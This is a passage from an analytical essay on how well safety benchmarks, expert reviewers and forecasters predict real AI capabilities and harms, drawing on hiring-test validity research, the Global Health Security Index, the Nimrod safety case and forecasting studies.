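When a safety score rises, the model may have become safer or may just have become better at tests. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

Desai and colleagues partly confirm this with newer data. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. On BBQ, for example, a model that reads more carefully will look less biased.

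The finding does not apply to every safety test. Over-refusal benchmarks check whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, and one of them, OR-Bench, was much more closely linked to other over-refusal tests than to any group of capability tests. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. A company could raise its model's refusal score by making the model more cautious, but the over-refusal score would probably get worse.

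The direction of a correlation also matters. Scores on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests were strongly negatively correlated with capability. If a high score on those tests means good behaviour, the more capable models behaved worse. Although such a test would still track capability, a developer could not use it for safetywashing, because making the model more capable would tend to lower the score.

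Even a strong positive correlation can have more than one explanation. More capable models may really be safer in some respects, for example because they are better at recognising disguised harmful requests. Companies with large budgets may also spend more on both capability and safety. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give one version of a model extra safety training without changing its capabilities, make another version more capable without extra safety training, and compare how their safety scores change. On a good safety test, the score should change mainly for the first version.

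### What experts contribute

Experts are hard to replace when a suite needs correct answers. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam are an argument for giving specialists more time with each question, and FutureHouse has released a smaller set of questions it has checked. Experts also know which tasks resemble real work. OpenAI's example is its GDPval suite, for which specialists write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. Private tasks are less likely to appear in models' training data.

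In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the choice of scoring method made the least difference for StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose designers had looked for specific requests that a model could realistically fulfil. It made the most difference for HarmEval, whose designers had used an automated filter to select highly toxic wording. The comparison covers only five suites, but it suggests that carefully selecting clear questions can prevent some disputes about marking.

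Experts can also find faults that automated checks miss. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers flagged more broken tasks than the AI agents did. They reported tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with the agents' 4.1 per cent. Some of the extra reports may have been false alarms, but the engineers were not simply repeating the agents' findings.

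Organisers could measure how good their reviewers are, which is much harder for reviewers of safety frameworks. They could mix deliberately faulty questions with carefully verified ones and count how many of each the reviewers approve. They could also ask reviewers to answer each question before seeing the official answer, so that a mistaken key would be less likely to sway them. If reviewers passed 95 per cent of the sound questions and 20 per cent of the faulty ones, they would be 4.75 times as likely to approve a sound question as a faulty one. Publishing that ratio with the suite would let users estimate how many faulty questions were left.

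## Expert-approved tests and indexes compared with later outcomes

Planting faulty questions would show whether reviewers notice mistakes, but finding out whether the test they approve predicts anything requires comparing its scores with later outcomes. Other fields have had the chance to do this. Employers check hiring tests against job performance, COVID-19 provided a check on an expert ranking of pandemic preparedness, and a military air crash led to an inquiry into the safety documents that officials had approved for the aircraft.

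### Matching a hiring test to the job

Employers often defend a hiring test by having specialists list the job's tasks and skills, compare them with the test's content, and approve the test if the two match. Employers can also check the test's criterion-related validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their job performance.

Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, argued that a good match between the content of a test and the content of a job gives an employer almost no information about how well test scores correlate with job performance. The main reason is that all the available tests correlate positively with one another and with performance, a pattern called positive manifold. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic and mechanical puzzles, and all three scores give some indication of how quickly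 they will learn a job.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that every test correlates at r with every other test and at v with job performance. The total score on k tests then correlates with performance at

R = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If each test correlates with performance at 0.3 (v) and with every other test at 0.5 (r), the total of any four tests correlates with performance at 0.38 (R). Two sets of four with no test in common would predict performance equally well, so experts would gain no accuracy by choosing carefully between them. The two totals would also correlate with each other at 0.8, so they would favour many of the same applicants. The choice would matter if the tests were unrelated to one another and only half of them predicted performance, each with a v of 0.3. Four tests from the predictive half would then give an R of 0.6, while four from the other half would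 give zero.

The example assumes that each test predicts equally well. If some predict much better than others, an expert who could identify them would still be useful, so Murphy's conclusion depends partly on how much real tests differ in accuracy. Murphy and two colleagues argued in *Positive Manifold Limits the Relevance of Content-Matching Strategies* (2009) that the conclusion holds for most sets of selection tests, including interviews and work samples as well as tests of mental ability. Evidence from the American armed forces supports it for mental ability tests. *Job analysis ratings and criterion-related validity* (Weekley, Labrador and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which general combinations of the forces' aptitude tests usually predicted about as well as combinations designed for a specific job.

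Carrier, Dalessio and Brown had tested the link more directly in 1990. According to Weekley and colleagues, they used ratings from three job interview forms, each with its own sample. They compared how well each item predicted performance with its score on Lawshe's content validity ratio, which rises with the share of experts who call the item essential. In one sample, items with higher ratios predicted performance significantly better. In the other two, the correlation was negative and not statistically significant. An employer who had only the experts' ratings could not have known whether the higher-rated items were better predictors.

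The experts may still have had some insight despite these results. People who write interview forms try to include only relevant items, and if the experts rated all of those items fairly high, there would have been little variation in the ratings for the predictions to match. But the same is usually true of an expert-approved test, since the experts have normally removed the items they disliked.

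### When content matters

Twelve papers responded to Murphy's article. Tonowski (2009), in *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”*, agreed that the main point about prediction was important but objected that some testing strategies depend on content. An employer who needs an electrician able to start on Monday has to know whether applicants understand wiring regulations, and a general ability test might only identify who would learn them fastest. Tonowski also argued that content is part of what gives a score its meaning, and that many people outside psychology think correlations are neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. An applicant rejected by a vocabulary test has a reasonable complaint even if it predicts as well as a wiring test, because a wiring test would have shown them what to study.

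Sproule made a stronger case in a monograph for the International Personnel Assessment Council, with evidence that direct assessments of job content predict performance better than indirect ones, except for general ability tests. Weekley and colleagues cite several meta-analyses that also found that assessments predicted better when employers had based them on an analysis of the job. They point out, though, that the analysis may not have caused the improvement, because competent test developers may both analyse jobs and build good tests.

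In *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?* (2009), Murphy replied that the twelve papers offered very little evidence that content validation, as psychologists usually do it, shows whether high scorers will do well at work. Murphy thought experts' views of content were best used to develop hypotheses about what a test will predict, which researchers would then check. Murphy had never proposed abandoning content review, since it affects whether people accept a test and whether an employer can defend it in court. Popham and Anastasi credited face validity with similar benefits.

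Murphy's argument is harder to apply to personality tests because, as Murphy recognised, they often correlate only weakly with one another, so the choice between them could matter. Weekley and colleagues examined 48 studies from 25 organisations. In each study, employees and supervisors who knew a job rated how important various personality traits were for doing it well. The researchers compared these ratings with how well tests of the same traits predicted the performance of more than 12,000 other employees.

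The correlation between experts' importance ratings for traits and how well those traits predicted job performance was about 0.5 for retail associates and retail managers, 0.56 for customer service representatives and −0.02 for sales professionals. Each figure rests on only 16 to 21 traits. With 20 traits, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.77, so the ratings contained some information, but the amount is uncertain. For retail managers, the experts rated initiative 4.49 out of 5 and self-control 4.46, but initiative correlated at 0.29 with performance and self-control at only 0.08. The experts' average ratings were highly consistent, with a mean reliability of 0.89, so checking their consistency would not have revealed that the ratings for sales jobs would fail to predict performance.

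Supervisors' ratings of importance matched the results better than those of people doing the job, at least in some job families. Weekley and colleagues had expected this because a supervisor sees several people do the same job well or badly. But performance was also measured by supervisors' ratings, so shared beliefs could explain the match too. If supervisors in a company believe that initiative makes a good manager, they may call it important and also give higher marks to managers who show it, whether or not those managers achieve more.

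*Subject Matter Expert Judgments Regarding the Relative Importance of Competencies* concludes that experts' importance ratings do not help employers choose the sets of tests that best predict performance. This is compatible with the results for single traits, because experts may have some idea which traits matter, but much of their advantage can disappear when an employer combines several overlapping tests.

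Experts' choice of questions may matter more for some AI evaluation suites than for others. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks on different subjects often rank models in similar orders, much like positive manifold. Experts may therefore add little by matching questions to a new task when the aim is a rough forecast of how well a model will do on it. Safety benchmarks often give conflicting results, so choosing the wrong one could have serious consequences. A test of whether a model helps with pathogens is more like the electrician's exam, because its users want to know about a specific danger and are trying to rule out general ability as the explanation.

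### Psychologists who could estimate a test's validity

A 1983 study by Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and colleagues is more encouraging about experts. The researchers asked experienced personnel psychologists to estimate, without collecting data, how strongly tests would predict performance. Weinberg (1988) describes the method in *The effect of job information and validity generalization information on expert judgments*. The psychologists considered six tests from a United States Navy battery and nine jobs. For each of the 54 combinations, the researchers compared the estimates with a correlation from at least 2,000 people, which left little room for sampling error. The estimates were accurate enough for the researchers to suggest that employers could use experts where a proper study was impossible or would be very small.

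In a 1971 review, the average validation study had 68 participants. If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.30, about 95 per cent of studies of that size will report a correlation between 0.07 and 0.50. An expert who knows that similar tests usually have a correlation near 0.30 can easily estimate it more accurately than such a study by ignoring the new data and giving the usual figure.

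Personnel psychologists had been publishing validation results for decades, so an experienced one would have seen many correlations for similar tests, including disappointing ones. This feedback probably explains much of their accuracy, though the study didn't examine how they had learned. Less experienced psychologists did worse when Hirsh, Schmidt and Hunter gave them the same task in 1986. That result fits the explanation, but other differences between the groups could also explain it.

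An experiment by Weinberg suggests how such estimates can go wrong. In it, 114 psychologists estimated test validities for clerical and sales jobs, and some saw a job title that did not match the skills described. When the skills were those of a sales job, they expected tests to predict better if the job was titled "clerical". They may have been recalling typical results for clerical work instead of reasoning from the skills. A summary of earlier research also raised their estimates for jobs titled "clerical", but did not significantly change their confidence.

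The navy task also favoured the experts. They were predicting scores on written training exams from those on other written tests, which is easier than predicting how sailors behave in an emergency. Weinberg objected that the researchers had averaged the errors over all 54 combinations, so the average could hide large mistakes about particular tests or jobs.

Experts did much worse in *Predicting Job Performance*, which compared their beliefs about the validity of different selection tools with the results of a published meta-analysis. Their beliefs were unrelated to the results (rank correlation −0.06), and they said they used the tools they believed to be most valid. Experts can evidently work in a well-researched field without learning what the research has found.

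Reviewers of AI safety frameworks could not have had the education that Schmidt's psychologists had, because there are no decades of frameworks with measured effects to study. People who design capability tests are in a better position. They could compare test scores with how much models help users in controlled trials, and gradually learn which kinds of question predict this well.

### A ranking of pandemic preparedness

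The Global Health Security Index resembles a panel's grades for AI companies more closely than a hiring test does. Health security specialists designed it to measure how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information on 37 indicators in six categories, such as laboratory capacity and emergency planning. The first edition appeared in 2019, before anyone knew about COVID-19, so the pandemic was an unusually clear test of what the specialists had chosen to measure.

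Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, recount that the first analyses found no sign of a benefit. Countries with the strongest capacities had reported the most infections and deaths, which made the index look useless or even backwards.

Two problems with the outcome measure could produce this result even if preparedness worked. A well-prepared country tests more people and records more causes of death, so it reports a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and age is the most important risk factor for dying of the disease.

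Suppose that in two countries the virus kills 1 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else. People over 65 make up 5 per cent of one population and 20 per cent of the other. The older country will lose 0.24 per cent of its people and the younger one about 0.10 per cent, even though both have protected each age group equally well. If the older country records every death and the younger one records only one in ten, the older country's death rate will appear about 25 times as high. Ledesma and colleagues cite research showing that in countries with weak surveillance systems, true deaths were commonly 50 to 100 times the reported number.

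To deal with under-reporting, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal conditions. Their figures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models death rates, and covered 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i in the country, and uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate for that age group in the United States. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many excess deaths as these U.S. death rates would have produced in a population of its size and age structure.

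Before the age adjustment, the index had a slight positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11), which could easily have been chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Allowing for national income, the excess-death ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional five points on the index (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.35). A 20-point difference would correspond to a ratio about 0.84 lower, which is large compared with the population-weighted average of 1.79.

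| What the researchers compared with the age-adjusted ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Risk environment (a category covering politics, infrastructure and social conditions) | −0.59 |
| Government effectiveness (one part of that category) | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Real-time surveillance and reporting | −0.12 |
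| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |
| Trade and travel restrictions | +0.04 |

The measures most specific to pandemics were among the weakest predictors. Government effectiveness alone correlated more strongly with the outcome than the whole index did. Ledesma and colleagues examined 50 indicators and sub-indicators, and only 18 were clearly related to fewer deaths after correction for the number of comparisons. The index may therefore have predicted deaths partly because well-governed countries score highly on it and also cope better with most emergencies. A minister who used the result to justify paying for more outbreak exercises would be relying on one of the weaker correlations. Exercises might still help, since a correlation across countries is a poor guide to what would happen if one country held more of them.

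The positive finding depends on IHME's figures. When the researchers replaced them with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, they did not get the same results. They have a good argument for preferring IHME's figures, because reported deaths were the source of the original problem. But in countries with poor death records, estimates of excess deaths come largely from a statistical model, whose assumptions could create or hide a relation with preparedness.

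The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, although the researchers ran a check with the 2019 edition. By 2021, the index's developers had seen much of the pandemic. Rose (2021) used excess-death data to examine whether the first edition contained the right variables, and according to the GHS Index website, the purpose was to inform later editions. Learning from results is sensible, but it means the figures for the 2021 edition do not show how well the experts' original choices forecast events. Several of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. Their adjustments are well founded, but researchers with no stake in the index might have given more weight to the estimates that did not agree.

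Changing the criterion made an apparently harmful index look useful. Anyone who compares AI companies' safety grades with reported incidents will have the same problem, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the outcome measure, and any adjustments to it, before they see the results. They will also have far fewer cases. With the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so a study would probably miss an effect as large as the one Ledesma and colleagues found.

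### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Officials had already approved a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to an extract from the official inquiry in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

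Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, found that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, even though the people who knew the aircraft best wrote it, another company advised on it, and a senior officer signed it. In paragraphs reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

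A reviewer of a safety case has to check whether it identifies the ways the aircraft could kill people and whether the evidence shows that those risks are under control. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved with the Nimrod widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of paperwork. A reviewer who starts from that assumption, however senior, is almost as likely to approve a safety case when the risks are not under control as when they are, so the approval is little evidence of safety.

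Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare disasters. A fleet with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic fire each year has a 74 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. The record is also less relevant if the aircraft has changed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that a suitable assessment would have identified risks from modifications to the Nimrod, including the one that let it refuel in the air. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that earlier incidents that may have been relevant to XV230 should have been treated as warnings.

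The wing commander who signed off the case did not correct any of this, having "failed to check carefully", according to the inquiry quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The same article describes a butcher whose hygiene plan had similar faults before an outbreak of food poisoning. The plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, and it left out the handling of bought-in products, which caused the outbreak. Environmental health officers had inspected the business without noticing either fault. An inspector could have refuted the cooling claim with little more than a thermometer and a clock, but finding the omission required comparing the plan with the butcher's daily work.

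In both cases, the approval may have been worse than no approval. Human Factors 101 says that the Nimrod safety case created a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety. A warning that the risks had not yet been properly assessed might at least have encouraged someone to examine them.

The Nimrod case cannot show how often sign-off fails, because public inquiries follow crashes. A careless safety case gets no inquiry if the aircraft never catches fire, and neither does a careful one that prevented a fire. Haddon-Cave also knew about the crash when he judged the safety case, and knowing the outcome makes a danger look more obvious than it did beforehand. But his criticisms do not depend entirely on his judgement, because they concern particular omissions in a document that other engineers can compare with the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2009), in the December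 statement *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

Sign-off on an AI model has much in common with this. The developer usually writes most of the evidence, and people may believe the next model is "safe anyway" because earlier ones caused no disaster. AI reviewers also have a harder job in one respect, because they often have no agreed way to find everything a model might do, whereas an engineer can trace a fuel pipe to see whether it runs near something hot. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the attitude of the person doing it. An outsider who sees only the signature cannot tell which attitude the reviewer had.

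## How well experts have forecast AI capabilities and harms

The wing commander who signed the Nimrod safety case was in effect predicting that the aircraft would not catch fire. People who approve a frontier safety framework make several such predictions. If the company plans to test its models every six months, they are predicting that no dangerous capability will appear and do damage between tests. If it relies on a filter to block questions about pathogens, they are predicting that the filter will work. Reviewers seldom write down these predictions with probabilities, so nobody can score them afterwards. Other groups of experts have made numerical forecasts about AI, and some of the outcomes are now known.

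### Test scores that arrived early

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on mathematics and language tests.

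| What happened | Probability specialists gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

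Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, the superforecasters by more than the specialists. If the four outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the resulting ratio would be about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved in general, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

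The climate questions weaken the case that the specialists' lead on AI reflects superior knowledge. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when specialists had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This could simply mean that people are hopeful about their own field.

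Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. A reviewer who thinks a dangerous capability is years away should at least have to explain why the current trend will not continue.

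Forecasters can learn from their misses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which progress on MATH and other tests fell far outside what most forecasters thought likely. By the second year, it reports, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

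Forecasts for 2025 were better still. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, including SWE-bench Verified. The median was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skill. Some forecasters had apparently relied on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend. Of the five benchmarks, Cybench is the most like the tests that trigger action under a safety framework.

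### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing group of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 it asked them how accurate the best model would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

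A reader of that post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best earlier models had solved three between them, with none of them solving more than one. The forecast was still far too low, but on a test this short each problem changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast "time horizons", a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An 80 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes four times out of five. The longest for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. A model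 reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, of which people had solved one in 25 years. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. One expert cited a remark by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. About a year after the survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

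Even so, the forecast for 2027 will probably score well. As the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland gave 2 per cent for 2027 because of this rule, and 40 per cent for 2030. Someone who gave 2 per cent for 2027 because AI seemed hopeless at mathematics will get the same score. Anyone using forecasting records to choose reviewers would need to read the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers.

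Question wording also led to a reporting error. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected this after readers of *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the survey had asked what share of panel members would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. An expected vote share is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain to win.

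### Two trials that found less help than expected

Experts have mostly underestimated AI capabilities so far. However, in studies that compared their forecasts with the results of randomised trials, they overestimated how much AI would help people do practical work.

In METR's trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well. They listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning specialists to predict the result from a detailed description of the study (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The table converts the answers into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

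| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain, but every group had wrongly predicted a speedup. The programmers' estimate afterwards is the most worrying figure for anyone who relies on experience, because they had just spent weeks doing the work and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

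METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. Returning programmers were 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 per cent faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may also have put people off. The original forecasts may have been wrong mainly about timing, since the 24 per cent saving that programmers predicted was badly wrong for early 2025 but plausible a year later.

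Laboratory biology matters more directly to safety frameworks. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research. One group had only the internet, while the other also had several language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what percentage of each group would finish all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

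| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, these results correspond to roughly five successes without the models and four with them. The interval around the success rate with the models runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, which is enough to reject the forecast of 27 per cent. There were too few successes to rule out a modest benefit from the models.

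Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. This is true of their forecasts of success rates, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It is less clear for the effect of AI, which is the estimate a safety framework needs. The superforecasters' medians imply that the models would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of only a third. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but they may have been more realistic about how much a chatbot would help.

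### Why the errors run both ways

The experts underestimated how soon models would pass tests and overestimated how well passing a test predicts helping someone do a job, an inference Kane calls extrapolation. A written test leaves out many of the things that slow practical work.

A model may therefore reach a framework's threshold for action before reviewers expect it to, while the danger that the threshold is meant to mark may come later. An early threshold is safer than a late one, but companies can dismiss it more easily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory result does not show that this was a mistake, since the companies were responding to uncertainty and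 newer models may help more.

Experts' risk estimates also depend on the kind of evidence they are asked to imagine. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median annual risk of 0.3 per cent for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that models had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues instead asked their respondents to suppose that models made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. The median risk of a large outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The respondents and definitions differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, it is odd that assuming greater laboratory success raised the estimate less than assuming a list of capabilities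 that included a test score.

### Cooke's classical model

An organiser can use Roger Cooke's classical model to score each expert, instead of asking which profession forecasts best. The experts answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below, respectively.

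These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5 per cent of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The mismatch between them is

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and the calibration score for N questions is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × I)

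where χ² follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. In words, C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, show a mismatch at least this large.

Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the answers are. With a uniform background range, the information in one answer is

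Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole range that lies in bin i. Narrower answers score higher. The organiser averages this over all the questions and multiplies it by C. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions about test scores between 0 and 100. For simplicity, the information score comes from one typical answer.

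| Expert | Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95%) | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10, 40, 80 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Moderate | 20, 40, 65 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Overconfident | 30, 40, 50 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 |

A perfectly calibrated expert would expect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 12. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes that expert, leaving the moderate expert with 69 per cent of the weight and the cautious one with 31 per cent. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of their probability distributions. All three experts gave 40 as their typical middle estimate, so a panel that asked only for best guesses could not have distinguished between them.

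An expert who repeatedly underestimated AI progress might have counts of 0, 3, 11 and 6. The calibration score would be about 0.0002, and the expert would get no weight. That may be too harsh, because the formula treats the 20 questions as independent, while a single unexpected advance can raise many AI scores at once. Organisers would do better to mix questions about model scores with questions on other topics, such as security breaches, company decisions and laboratory work.

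Organisers who weight experts' forecasts also need to test the weights on questions they did not use to set them, because a weighting scheme will always look good on the answers it was built from. In cross-validation, the organiser calculates weights from some of the questions, uses them to forecast the rest, and compares the result with that of an equally weighted panel. How much weighting helps depends on how much the experts differ in accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Differences between individuals could be larger, but these figures suggest that organisers should try plain aggregation before anything more elaborate.

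### From near-term accuracy to rare catastrophes

Scores on short-term questions would be most useful if they showed whom to trust about disasters. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

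Parry and colleagues found something similar. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.18 per cent for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 per cent for the whole sample. That difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the sample, where the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

Waiting for outcomes will not settle such disagreements soon. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 0.03 per cent. Each year without a catastrophe favours the second expert by a factor of only 0.9997 / 0.997, or about 1.003. It would take around 850 such years for the evidence to favour the second expert by 10 to 1, whereas a single catastrophe would favour the first expert by that much.

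Good calibration on ordinary questions does not guarantee good calibration on important ones. A study of about a million forecasting questions and contracts found that collective forecasts in 12 domains generally matched how often events happened. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

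Near-term questions can still test the reasons behind a risk estimate. Someone may think a biological attack is unlikely because novices can't do the laboratory work, or because almost nobody wants to try. The Active Site trial provides evidence only about the first reason. After 65 of Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their views also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the trial may not be the only cause.

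### Scoring the people who approve frameworks

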